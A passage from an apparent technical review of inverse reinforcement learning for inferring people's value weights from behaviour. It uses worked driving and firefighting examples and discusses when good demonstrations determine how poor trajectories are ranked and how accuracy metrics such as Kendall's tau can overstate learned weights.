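| Learner minus expert | 0.134 | −0.142 |
| Weights before the update | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Weights after an update with λ = 1 | 0.266 | 0.742 |

The learner acts more professionally than the expert but saves fewer lives, so the update lowers the weight on professionalism and raises the weight on saving lives. This one update moves the weights most of the way to the expert's. The algorithm then computes a new policy and new totals, which are closer to the expert's.

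Updates stop when the learner's feature totals match the expert's. Ziebart and colleagues note that the learner then performs as well as the expert whatever the expert's true weights are, because the return is a weighted sum of those totals. This guarantee concerns average behaviour, so it falls under the imitation standard. The update never compares one poor trajectory with another.

### Where poor trajectories enter

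Poor trajectories enter mainly through stage one. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues generated the data for this stage by taking the policy that does best on a single value and replacing its action with a random one 80% of the time. If each state in the firefighter simulation has one best action, a random choice will be that action one time in seven, so about 34 of the 50 actions in a typical trajectory are mistakes by the standard of that value. Stage one receives thousands of these trajectories, with an exact label on every pair.

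However, these labels concern one value at a time. Neither stage receives a ranking of poor trajectories by the expert's overall priorities, so that ranking has to come from multiplying the value rewards from stage one by the weights from stage two.

Stage two uses only the expert's own behaviour. In the road network, the experts always take a best route, so their trips contain no mistakes. The firefighting experts are soft-optimal and do make mistakes, but very poor trajectories are rare and hardly affect the experts' average totals, in which each trajectory counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Both simulations have only two or three weights to learn, and only their proportions matter, so even good behaviour may be enough to determine the ranking of poor trajectories.

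The weights cannot correct errors in a value reward. If stage one overrated the professionalism of evacuating people from a fierce fire, stage two could compensate only by lowering the weight on professionalism in every situation, including those where the value reward was correct.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also ran stage two with the true value rewards in place of the learned ones. Those runs needed no comparisons. Their information about poor trajectories came from the true value rewards, which already included the correct score for every bad action, rather than from expert behaviour.

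The expert data were unusually good too. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had the simulated experts' policies, so they computed the experts' visit frequencies exactly, by the method in the third step of the loop, instead of estimating them from demonstrations. For the firefighters, they also built the experts' policies with the soft-optimal formula that the learner assumes, so the learner's model of the expert was correct by construction. A person would provide a limited number of trajectories and would probably fit the formula only loosely.

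Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues averaged the firefighters' totals over 1,000 sampled trajectories, and these averages varied by about 0.02 to 0.06 between repetitions. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trajectories, so averages over ten demonstrations would vary by roughly 0.2 to 0.6. The gaps in the worked update were only 0.134 and −0.142, so with ten demonstrations the first weight could easily have moved the wrong way.

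Ziebart and colleagues used a larger sample of real behaviour, fitting their model to trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from a data set covering more than 100,000 miles. They learned weights for 22 road features, such as road type and left turns, and tested the model on 7,403 other trips. Its most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for a model based on expected travel times. This is good evidence that the method can learn from noisy data, but the test measured how well the model imitated drivers. It did not measure whether the weights would correctly rank two routes that no taxi driver would take.

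The weights can also be learned directly from poor trajectories, as Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) do in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They repeat the first article's warning about rewards learned from behaviour. Their simulated agents compare pairs of trajectories on each value and by the agents' overall priorities, labelling each comparison a win, tie or loss. A fifth of the initial trajectories come from a random policy. The algorithm later collects comparisons of trajectories from the policies it is learning, because arbitrary pairs may give too little information about the behaviour that agents actually choose.

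The drawback is that every agent has to answer questions. In the two-stage method, experts compare trajectories once to fix the value rewards for everyone, and after that a new person only has to be observed.

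## When a few weights settle the order of trajectories nobody demonstrated

The second stage of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' method learns only two or three weights, and only their proportions affect the order of trajectories. With two values, the aggregation function depends on a single number, the weight w on efficiency, because sustainability gets 1 − w. If a driver's good choices determine w, they also determine the order of every pair of routes, including routes the driver would never take. But good choices often fit a range of weights, and the order of two poor routes can change within that range.

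### How each choice cuts the range

The highway driver's weights of 2 and 1 correspond to w = 2/3. Suppose the country road no longer exists and the map has two much worse routes, a long detour and a steep mountain pass.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Return for any w | Return at w = 2/3 | Return at w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, city centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −2.0 + 0.2w | −1.87 | −1.92 |
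| 2, highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −1.2 − 0.9w | −1.80 | −1.56 |
| 3, detour | −3.0 | −2.6 | −2.6 − 0.4w | −2.87 | −2.76 |
| 4, pass | −2.4 | −3.4 | −3.4 + 1.0w | −2.73 | −3.00 |

A strictly optimal driver always takes the highway. The highway beats the city centre when 0.8 is greater than 1.1w, so the earlier limit of 8/3 on the ratio of the weights is equivalent to a limit of 0.727 on w. One observed trip rules out every higher w, but every w from 0 to 0.727 reproduces the driver's behaviour perfectly. The detour and the pass swap ranks within that range, at w = 0.571. The driver prefers the pass to the detour, while an algorithm that settles on w = 0.4 ranks the detour higher. It imitates the driver without error but orders five of the six pairs correctly.

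The grounding alone settles four of those five pairs, without demonstrations. The city centre and the highway each beat the detour and the pass on both values, so every weighted sum without negative weights ranks them higher. The driver's choice settles the fifth pair, the city centre and the highway, and the order of the detour and the pass remains open.

With three values, the possible weights fill a triangle and each choice cuts it along a straight line. With more values, the cut is a plane. If Φ(τ) lists a trajectory's totals on the separate values, choosing τ over τ′ implies

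w · (Φ(τ) − Φ(τ′)) ≥ 0

where w is now the list of all the weights and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. Weights on one side of the plane satisfy this inequality, and the choice rules out those on the other side. The weights that survive every cut form the region of consistent weights. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this region the policy's "behavioral equivalence class", because all the weights in it make the expert's policy optimal.

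Comparing two undemonstrated trajectories also defines a plane. If that plane misses the region, all the consistent weights agree on the order, so the demonstrations settle it. If the plane passes through the region, as it does for the detour and the pass, some weights that reproduce the demonstrations perfectly will get the order wrong.

Asking the driver to compare the two poor routes would narrow the range to between 0.571 and 0.727. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that unlimited comparisons leave a smaller region than unlimited optimal demonstrations in the same environment, provided at least one comparison cuts through the region the demonstrations leave. If the city centre and the highway were the only routes, the two regions would be identical. In their example with only five pieces of feedback,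 however, demonstrations left the smallest region. A demonstration implies that the chosen trajectory is at least as good as every alternative, while a comparison concerns a single pair.

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) make comparisons more useful by inventing pairs of trajectories whose plane cuts the remaining region of weights roughly in half. The number of comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights and only with the logarithm of the required precision. In the two-value example, seven halvings would narrow the range from 0.727 to less than 0.01. However, one mistaken answer can permanently rule out the true weights.

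Observing a driver gives no such control over where the cuts fall, and the driver may not choose optimally. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) allows the expert's return to fall short of the best by up to ε, which loosens every cut by that amount. The highway trip then permits any w up to 0.818 if ε is 0.1, and every w if ε is 0.3.

### Choosing one set of weights from the region

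*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that matching the expert's totals is not enough to identify the weights. An algorithm usually has to return one set of weights, so it needs a rule for choosing among those that fit. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the expert beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

That rule gives the wrong order here. The highway beats its closest alternative, the city centre, by 0.8 − 1.1w. This margin is widest when w is 0, so the rule selects that value, which implies that the driver doesn't care about travel time at all and ranks the detour above the pass. The midpoint of the range, 0.364, gives the same wrong order, as does about 79% of the range.

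*Promptable Behaviors* (2023), which infers a person's weights from demonstrations, comparisons or spoken instructions, starts its search from several sets of weights and averages the results to make the prediction more robust. This helps if some searches end at weights that fit poorly. But when many weights fit equally well, the average depends on the starting points and is no more likely than a single result to rank the pass and the detour correctly.

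### What second-best choices add

A soft-optimal driver provides much more information. Suppose the driver chooses each route with probability proportional to exp(βR(τ)), with β equal to 5. The driver then takes the highway on 57.8% of trips, the city centre on 41.4%, the pass on 0.5% and the detour on 0.3%. The log-odds of the highway over the city centre, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies, are

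log(P(highway) / P(city centre)) = β(0.8 − 1.1w)

The left-hand side is 0.333. Dividing by 5 gives 0.067, and solving for w gives 2/3. The two good routes therefore determine the weight exactly, and with that weight the pass ranks above the detour.

The observed frequencies will vary by chance, but a fairly small sample is enough. After about 60 trips, the true weight is two standard errors from 0.571, the point where the poor routes switch order. In 60 trips the driver would take one of the poor routes only 0.5 times on average. Counting how often the driver takes each one would require nearly 5,000 trips to establish their order with the same confidence. Estimating the weight takes fewer trips because all the routes share it, so frequent choices provide information about rare ones.

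Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a general condition for which weights can be learned this way. A change in the weights leaves a soft-optimal expert's behaviour the same exactly when it changes the rewards by a potential shaping, ignoring steps that never occur. Whether such a change exists depends on the environment and the grounding, not on the expert's weights. So if one soft-optimal driver's weights can be identified on a given map, every other soft-optimal driver's can be too. In a deterministic environment, changes that can't be detected from behaviour again don't affect the ranking of complete trajectories from the same start.

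Their 1/n rate also applies to the squared error in the weights, and they prove that no method can do much better when chance plays no part and the model of the expert is correct. The earlier caveat also applies, because their error measure barely counts changes that have little effect on good trips, even if those changes matter a great deal for bad ones.

Good behaviour can determine the ranking of poor trajectories in this way only if the grounding is correct and the expert's priorities are a weighted sum of the values. The expert's choices must also include enough independent contrasts between the values, and the learner must know what makes the expert deviate from the best choice.

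### When the grounding is wrong

An error in the score of a good route can reverse the order of two poor ones. Suppose the learned grounding gives the highway −1.5 on sustainability instead of −1.2, while every other score is correct. The log-odds formula becomes β(0.5 − 0.8w), and the same observed trips now imply that w is 0.54, just below 0.571. The learned function therefore ranks the detour above the pass, even though its value scores for both are correct.

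The fit does not reveal this error, because the wrong weight and the wrong score together reproduce the highway and city-centre frequencies exactly. An error in the scores of the poor routes is even harder to detect from demonstrations, because the driver almost never takes those routes.

### When the demonstrations contain too little contrast

Some trips involve no conflict between values. If one route is worse than another by 0.3 on both efficiency and sustainability, the log-odds between them are 0.3β for every w. We can therefore estimate β, but not the weights, from a driver's choices between these routes. A strictly optimal driver would take the better route whatever the weights.

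The same problem can arise when a road closes. If the highway closes, the driver takes the city centre, which beats the detour and the pass on both values, so the range of consistent weights doesn't change. The driver has to choose between the detour and the pass only when the highway and the city centre are both closed, and that choice cuts the range at 0.571.

Values can also conflict so slightly that learning the weights takes an impractical amount of data. Suppose two routes differ by 0.1 on efficiency and by 0.05 in the opposite direction on sustainability. The log-odds are then β(0.05 − 0.15w), which changes with w about seven times more slowly than in the earlier example. Reaching the same precision would take about 3,200 trips instead of 60. Correlated values cause this problem, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues encountered it in their road network, where fuel use and travel time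 tend to rise together.

Correlation is harmless if it holds on every possible route. If fuel use were always exactly proportional to travel time, no one could learn the weights from data, but all weights would produce the same order. The problem arises when good routes follow the pattern and poor ones break it, as the pass does by being quicker than the detour but burning more fuel.

With m values, only m − 1 proportions are unknown, and a soft-optimal expert with a known β must face at least m − 1 independent trade-offs to reveal them. Suppose safety is a third value and all of the driver's usual routes are equally safe. Observing more trips on those routes will never show how much safety matters to the driver, so we can't tell how the driver would rank an icy road against a slow but safe one. Larian and colleagues prove more generally that if the trajectories possible in one environment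 never differ along some combination of values, even unlimited feedback from that environment leaves an ambiguity that a second environment can resolve.

Their experiments in grid worlds with the same true weights but different layouts illustrate the benefit of varied environments. An algorithm selected layouts and feedback to expose as many new constraints as possible. In the simpler of two domains, demonstrations from an average of about four layouts were enough to learn weights that led to optimal behaviour in ten unseen layouts. The same amount of feedback spread at random gave worse results. This is encouraging, but the teacher knew the true weights in advance, and the test measured the behaviour the weights produced, not how they ranked poor trajectories.

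The other domain had lava squares, which carried by far the largest penalty. Because randomly selected pairs of trajectories seldom differed in whether the agent touched lava, many comparisons gave no information about the most important weight. Feedback from stopping the agent partway through a trajectory worked better, because the stops tended to come just before it entered the lava.

In the extreme case, an observer could watch the same expert in every possible task, including tasks that add extra rewards known to the observer. According to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), two reward functions that assign a number to each state lead to the same optimal behaviour in all these tasks only if they differ by a constant. Enough variety in tasks can therefore replace mistakes as a source of information, even when the expert is strictly optimal, though no real person faces every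 task.

### When the learner misjudges the noise

The log-odds of two routes give one equation, β(0.8 − 1.1w) = 0.333, with two unknowns. A learner that assumes β is 1 when it is really 5 infers that w is 0.42 and wrongly ranks the detour above the pass. Any assumed β below about 1.9 gives the same wrong order. Overestimating β is safer in this example because it moves the estimate of w towards 0.727, where the order of the poor routes is still correct.

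An extra contrast can also reveal β. If the country road from the earlier example reopens, the log-odds of the country road over the highway are β(0.2 − 0.7w), or −1.33 for this driver. Together, the two equations give w = 2/3 and β = 5. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route choice, notes that rescaled rewards can be impossible to tell apart if the noise is rescaled to match. For example, doubling both weights and halving β changes neither the behaviour nor the order of trajectories, so this ambiguity is harmless as long as the learner does not fix both β and the total of the weights in advance.

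More contrasts can't correct a formula of the wrong form, however, and the same review warns that a learned reward can absorb constraints and beliefs that the model omits. Suppose another driver has a w of 0.4 and the same β of 5. This driver takes the highway on 86% of the mornings when it is open, but it is closed on 30% of mornings, which the observer doesn't know. Overall, the driver takes the highway about 60% of the time and the city centre about 40%, which implies a w of 0.65. The observer would conclude that this driver prefers the pass, when the opposite is true.

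### When the priorities are not a weighted sum

Research on multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent balances several rewards, often assumes that the rewards combine as a weighted sum. For example, *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) assumes that when a person prefers one policy to another, some admissible set of weights gives the preferred policy the higher total. This assumption excludes anyone who does not trade one value for another at a constant rate.

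One alternative is a threshold. Suppose a driver refuses any route that scores below −2.5 on either value, and has three options:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| B | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| C | −2.1 | −2.1 |

The driver takes C. A weighted sum ranks C above A only if w is at most 0.45, and above B only if w is at least 0.55, so no w fits. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) proves a related result for reward functions that are linear in known features. If no plane separates the features of the expert's actions from those of other actions at any stage, the only such reward function that fits is zero everywhere. It gives all trajectories the same score, so it can't be used to rank them.

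An observer who finds an empty region at least knows that something is wrong. An algorithm that assumes soft-optimal behaviour will produce weights anyway. If β is fixed and the weights add up to 1, the best fit to a driver who always takes C is w = 0.5. A and B then each have a return of −2.0 and C has a return of −2.1, so C ranks last even though the driver always takes it.

Thresholds can also go unnoticed. The highway driver may refuse any route that scores below −1.5 on sustainability, which excludes every route except the highway. That behaviour is consistent with every w below 0.727, so no one could tell from the trips that the weighted sum is the wrong model.

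Another alternative is strict priorities, where a driver who puts safety first compares routes on safety and considers time only to break ties. On any finite set of trips, a weighted sum can reproduce this order if the weight on safety is large enough, but demonstrations may not show how large it has to be. Suppose the driver accepts an extra 10 minutes for one more unit of safety. This implies that a unit is worth at least 10 minutes. Now suppose one of two poor trips is safer by 0.1 units but takes 30 minutes longer. The driver still prefers the safer trip, but a weighted sum ranks it higher only if a unit of safety is worth more than 300 minutes. A learned value of 20 or even 200 minutes would fit the demonstration but rank these trips incorrectly.

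People may also decline to rank some trajectories. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let experts label two trajectories as "incomparable" when each is better on a different value. They argue that this answer can be rational, although the usual practice is to discard it. A driver might well give this answer about the detour and the pass. A weighted sum cannot represent it, because it always scores one trajectory higher or both exactly the same.

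They replace the single score with several and treat a preference as clear when one trajectory is better on all of them. This makes learning harder. They prove that with two or more values, no model of the answers that meets their basic requirements has a convex training loss, meaning one without misleading low points where training can get stuck. Using several scores also means that some pairs of poor trajectories may have no correct order to learn.

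### When the weights change with context

*Promptable Behaviors* assumes that a person's weights stay constant. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that a driver may generally prefer efficiency but prioritize sustainability in densely populated areas. A single learned weight then describes neither kind of driving.

Suppose w is 0.8 on trips outside town and 0.3 on trips in town, β is 5, and the driver makes equal numbers of each kind of trip. Each trip involves a choice between two routes that differ in the same way as the highway and the city centre. The driver takes the more sustainable route on 91% of trips in town and 40% of those outside, or about 66% overall. An observer who pools the data would infer a w of 0.61. That value ranks two poor routes like the detour and the pass correctly for trips outside town but incorrectly for trips in town.

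If the observer knows where each context begins and ends, the weighted sum still works. Efficiency in town and efficiency elsewhere become separate values, as do the two kinds of sustainability, and a trip that crosses the boundary is scored on all four. The observer now has to learn three ratios between weights instead of one. Trips that stay in one context can reveal the balance between efficiency and sustainability there. To rank trips that cross the boundary, the observer also needs to see a strictly optimal driver make choices that trade time in town against time elsewhere.

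*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trains agents to adapt when the weights change, but it gives them the current weights, so they don't have to infer them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave the inference problem to future work, including whether an algorithm could use behaviour to discover the boundaries between contexts. Discovering the boundaries would be harder than learning the weights for known contexts, because a change in the driver's choices might reflect new priorities or a different set of available roads.

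## How trajectory-comparison accuracy is measured and what moves the score

Several of the errors described so far, such as a wrong β or a wrong score for one good route, don't affect how well a learned function fits the demonstrations. To find them, a tester has to compare the learned order with the true one on other trajectories, which is straightforward in a simulation because the experimenter wrote the true function. Trajectory-comparison accuracy is the share of test pairs that the learned function orders as the true one does. On some sets of pairs, even badly wrong weights would score 95%.

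### Scoring a set of pairs

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measured accuracy in four steps:

1. Draw 1,000 pairs of randomly selected trajectories.
2. Compute the returns of both trajectories in each pair, once with the true function and once with the learned one.
3. For each function, record whether the first trajectory is better, worse or equally good. Returns within 0.04 of each other count as equal.
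4. Count the pairs for which both functions give the same result, and divide by 1,000.

They used this procedure to test the grounding alone by giving both functions the same weights, so that only the value rewards differed. They also used it to test the whole method by comparing the true function with one whose weights and value rewards were both learned. An error that appears only in the second test must involve the weights.

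The four routes from the previous section make a small test set of six pairs. With a true weight of 2/3 on efficiency and a learned weight of 0.4, the true and learned functions disagree only about the detour and the pass, so the accuracy is five out of six, or 83%.

The third step uses a tolerance because a neural network almost never gives two trajectories exactly the same return, so without one the learned function could hardly ever match a true tie. But a wider tolerance can lower the score. If it were 0.1 in the example, the city centre and the highway would tie under the true function, where their returns differ by 0.07, but not under the learned one, where they differ by 0.36. The accuracy would fall to four out of six.

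Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues justify their choice of 0.04 by noting that it affected fewer than 7% of comparisons in every case. It therefore can't have changed any score by more than seven percentage points, but that is still a large difference when scores are close to 100%.

A tolerance also makes the score depend on the scale of the weights. Doubling all the learned weights doesn't change the order of the trajectories, but it doubles the differences in their values, so fewer pairs count as ties. The comparison is fair only if both sets of weights add up to the same total.

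### Kendall's tau and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Statisticians usually measure the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) defines it as the probability that a random pair has the same order in both rankings minus the probability that it has opposite orders. Without ties, these probabilities are the accuracy and one minus the accuracy, so

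tau = 2 × accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 95% corresponds to a tau of 0.9, and the 83% in the example corresponds to 0.67. Guessing at random on each pair gives a tau of about 0, and a completely reversed order gives −1.

This relation does not hold when there are ties, and statisticians have proposed several versions of tau for that case. *Ties Matter* (2023), a paper on judging automatic measures of translation quality, recommends reporting accuracy instead, mainly because readers can interpret it directly as a proportion of pairs. The paper also recommends counting a correctly predicted tie as a success, as the fourth step above does.

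Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, chose a version called tau-b, which adjusts for ties, and built the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient on it:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the reward function and the reference ranking put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number that tie only in the reference ranking. In the example with a tolerance of 0.1, P is 4, Q is 1, X₀ is 0 and Y₀ is 1, so the coefficient is 3/√30, or about 0.55.

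The coefficient's formula excludes pairs that tie in both rankings. If ties count as successes, adding 94 such pairs to the six in the example would raise the accuracy from 67% to 98% but leave the coefficient at 0.55. A tester who counts ties this way should therefore report how many there were.

The coefficient is designed for cases where nobody has a true reward function. The reference can be a person's ranking, and it doesn't have to cover every pair. Muslimani and colleagues also note that the coefficient can compare two reward functions, which is the use that matters for a learned aggregation function.

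It can also rank probability distributions over trajectories by their average return. In one of their examples, a safe drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A car that drives safely nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes averages 4, so it ranks above staying parked. Comparisons like this are useful where chance affects the outcome, because a test on single drives may penalise the learned function for getting an order wrong that it could not have learned from any demonstration.

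In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the coefficient helps people choose reward weights by hand. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of the reward function in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. All saw the returns their weights gave to pairs of example landings, and six also saw the coefficient after every change. Agents trained with the final weights from the group that saw the coefficient touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts, against 20% for the other group. Because the groups had only six and five people, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

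The same paper turns the coefficient into a training objective. Each pair normally contributes +1 or −1, which gives no indication of which small change in the weights would help. The modified version, Soft-TAC, makes the contribution rise smoothly with the difference in return. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses the original coefficient for evaluation, comparing reward functions learned from ratings with the simulator's true rewards.

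### Why wrong weights can score well

How high a score is depends on how closely the differences in learned return follow the differences in true return across the test pairs. Suppose these two differences are jointly normal with mean zero and have correlation ρ. Then

accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π

Hansen and Luo (2023) give the equivalent formula for tau, (2/π) arcsin ρ, in *Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation*, a paper on measuring how stock prices move together. They trace the formula to work by Greiner in 1909 and Sheppard in 1899.

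The formula can be explained by plotting each test pair as a point whose coordinates are the differences between its two trajectories on two values, with the axes stretched until the cloud of points is round. Each set of weights corresponds to a straight line through the centre of the cloud, with the first trajectory ranked higher on one side and the second on the other. Two functions rank a pair differently only if its point lies between their lines. If the lines cross at 18 degrees, those points make up 18/180 of the cloud, so the accuracy is 90%. The correlation is the cosine of the same angle.

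Assuming a zero mean is harmless because the order of the trajectories in a pair is arbitrary. Normality is a stronger assumption, although totals over many steps are often close to normal. Hansen and Luo show that the formula holds for the wider family of elliptical distributions, and roughly for two distributions outside it. They also warn that it can fail badly if many differences are close to zero, because a tiny change then reverses the order of a pair but hardly affects the correlation. Nearly tied trajectories could cause this problem.

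By this formula, an accuracy of 95% requires a correlation of about 0.988, which seems hard to reach. But the correlation can be high for reasons that have little to do with the weights. Suppose a driver cares only about efficiency, and the learned function depends only on sustainability. The correlation between the two functions is then the correlation between the two values. The table shows the accuracy of this learned function, and of one with equal weights, if both values vary equally. All the figures are calculated under the normal assumption.

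| Correlation between the values | Accuracy with only the wrong value | Accuracy with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 93% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 98% |

When the two values have a correlation of 0.9, a function that gives no weight to the only value the driver cares about still scores 86%. Smaller mistakes are even harder to detect. A function with a learned weight of 0.4 instead of 2/3, the mistake that reversed the ranking of the detour and the pass, scores 96% at that correlation and 83% when the values are uncorrelated.

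The values can be highly correlated across whole trips even if they are unrelated on any single stretch of road. Every stretch takes time and burns fuel, so a long trip tends to be worse on both. Suppose trips have 30 stretches on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Each stretch adds an average of 1 to the trip's total on each value, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two amounts are independent. The totals for whole trips then have a correlation of 0.93. Under the normal assumption, a function that uses only the wrong value scores 88%, and a rule that ignores both values and always prefers the trip with fewer stretches scores 91%.

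### Making the test harder

Because of these effects, a tester should report how some deliberately poor functions score on the same pairs. These could use equal weights, each value on its own or, where trajectories differ in length, the number of steps. Testing them requires no new data. If equal weights score 93% and a learned function scores 95%, the learned function makes five errors per hundred pairs instead of seven, but most of its accuracy was available without observing the expert.

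Pairs on which the values conflict are more informative about the weights. If one trajectory is better on every value, all non-negative weights rank it first, so these pairs test only the grounding. When the grounding is correct and there are no ties, every error has to fall on a pair where the values conflict. Writing c for the share of such pairs in the test, we get

accuracy on conflicting pairs = 1 − (1 − overall accuracy)/c

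This equation doesn't require a normal distribution. If two values are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, c is about 14%, so a function that scores 95% overall orders only about 65% of the conflicting pairs correctly. Equal weights score 93% overall but order only half of those pairs correctly, the same as chance. In the example with four routes, the values conflict on two of the six pairs, and the learned function orders one of those correctly.

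Random sampling may produce few conflicting pairs, so the tester may have to search for them. Accuracy on them would be lower than on random pairs, but it would better measure whether the algorithm learned the right priorities from the expert's behaviour.

#### The size of the difference

Overall accuracy counts ranking a crash above a scratch as one error, the same as misordering two trips that differ by a few harmless seconds. The next table therefore groups pairs by their true difference in return, measured in standard deviations of that difference across the test. Its figures are again based on normally distributed values with a correlation of 0.9 and a driver who cares about only one of them.

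| True difference | Function with 95% overall | Equal weights | Only the wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74% | 67% | 58% |
| 0.5 | Over 99% | 99% | 85% |
| 1 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 98% |

The best function makes almost all its errors on pairs that are nearly tied. A test should not consist only of clearly different trajectories, because the table shows that even the function that uses the wrong value is right 98% of the time when the difference is one standard deviation.

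In practice, scoring functions aren't always most accurate when the differences are large. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to score camera images of simulated robots by how well the task was going. They tested it on pairs of moments instead of whole trajectories, but the same test design works for both. Accuracy was above 80% when the true rewards differed by 6% to 70% of their range, and fell when the difference was larger.

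They attribute the fall to how they collected the data. Once a robot had solved its task, it began to act randomly, so two nearly identical images could have very different rewards. For example, the network couldn't identify the exact frame in which an object slipped out of the gripper. A single overall figure would have hidden these errors, which involve the largest differences in reward. The reported accuracies may also be slightly inflated, because Krack and colleagues used the best camera configuration and the best wording of the instructions for each task.

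#### The quality of the trajectories

Testing whether a function can rank poor behaviour requires measuring its accuracy on poor trajectories separately. Krack and colleagues computed Kendall's tau within expert trajectories and within random ones. The network ordered moments in the random trajectories much less accurately, even though its training data included both kinds. Rewards in random trajectories stay low, so the order depends on small differences. Krack and colleagues note that a robot learning from scratch most needs correct rewards in these trajectories, because its early behaviour is random.

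It would help to divide whole trajectories into random, middling and near-best groups, and to report accuracy separately for pairs within each group and pairs across groups. Pairs across groups are usually easy to rank, and they can dominate the score. If half of the test pairs compare a near-best trajectory with a random one, and the learned function ranks all of those correctly, it would score 80% overall while ranking only 60% of the remaining pairs correctly.

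Adding randomness to a single good policy may not produce enough variety, because random actions mostly produce aimless behaviour. Testing on aimless behaviour would not show whether a function ranks a fast, dangerous trip below a slow, safe one. For the Lunar Lander study, Muslimani and colleagues collected trajectories from agents trained with different reward functions, which leads the agents to fail in different ways.

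#### Starting states and environments

A test should cover many starting states but mostly compare trajectories that begin in the same state. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential shaping, which expert behaviour can't reveal, preserves the order of all trajectory distributions if and only if they share the same distribution of starting states. Pairs with different starting states are still worth testing if someone will use the function to compare them, but their results should be reported separately.

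Testing in a new environment can reveal errors that are hard to detect in the original one. If time and fuel use rise together on one map, wrong weights may lower accuracy by only a few points there, but by many more on a map where the fastest roads burn the most fuel. The true weights are the same on both maps as long as the grounding is the same, so a large drop in accuracy is a sign that the learned weights are wrong.

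Krack and colleagues tried an even larger change. Their network had learned to score the opening of a drawer, and they tested it on closing one. Accuracy fell from 93% to 51%, close to chance. Tau fell from 0.82 to 0.47, which without ties would correspond to an accuracy of about 74%. The two results differ so much partly because tau compared only moments within the same trajectory, while accuracy also compared moments from different trajectories.

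They attribute the fall largely to the true rewards for closing the drawer, which are almost all-or-nothing. In random trajectories the true reward is nearly always zero, while the network gives graded scores. Within expert trajectories, tau fell only from 0.94 to 0.72, so the network had learned something that carried over to the new task, though the overall accuracy does not reflect this.

#### The number of trajectories

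With 1,000 independent pairs and an accuracy of 95%, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. It is larger if the same trajectories appear in many pairs. For example, 45 trajectories make 990 pairs, but one unusual trajectory affects 44 of them. The variance formula in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010), which assumes normal data, gives these pairs a standard error of about 1.1 points at 95% accuracy and about 2.5 points at 86%. The second figure is more than twice the standard error for independent pairs at the same accuracy. Reporting only the number of pairs may therefore make the result look more precise than it is.

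### When people supply the true order

When the expert is a person, there is no true function to consult, only the person's judgements. The tester then has to decide what those judgements measure. Most research assumes that people prefer the trajectory with the larger sum of rewards, apart from random errors. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people respond more to regret, which measures how far a trajectory departs from the best possible decisions. Where chance plays no part, the regret of a fragment is

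regret = V\*(start) − (sum of rewards + V\*(end))

where V\* is again the best return available from a state. This is the total cost of the mistakes in the fragment. Suppose every step costs 1, and one fragment takes two steps towards the goal while another takes two steps away from it. Both have a sum of −2. The regret of the first is 0 and that of the second is 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to return.

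In another of their examples, one fragment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall, and a second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first fragment has the higher sum of rewards, since the scrape has a negative reward and the first car hasn't hit the wall yet. Most people would presumably prefer the second, which has the lower regret.

Knox and colleagues tested this with a delivery game in which a van moves around a grid. They first taught the players the true reward for each event, in dollars. After excluding players who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 judgements from 50 people. They measured how well each model predicted these judgements using a loss, where lower is better. The loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. This means that the typical probability each model assigned to a player's actual answer was about 50%, 54% and 57%,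 respectively.

Regret is therefore the better of the two models, but individual answers remained hard to predict. A separate analysis supports the idea behind regret, because among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, players still tended to prefer the fragment that left the van in a better position relative to its start.

If people judge by regret and the tester scores fragments by summed reward, even a perfectly learned function will seem to rank some pairs wrongly. Knox and colleagues point out that regret and summed reward agree when both trajectories begin in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance.

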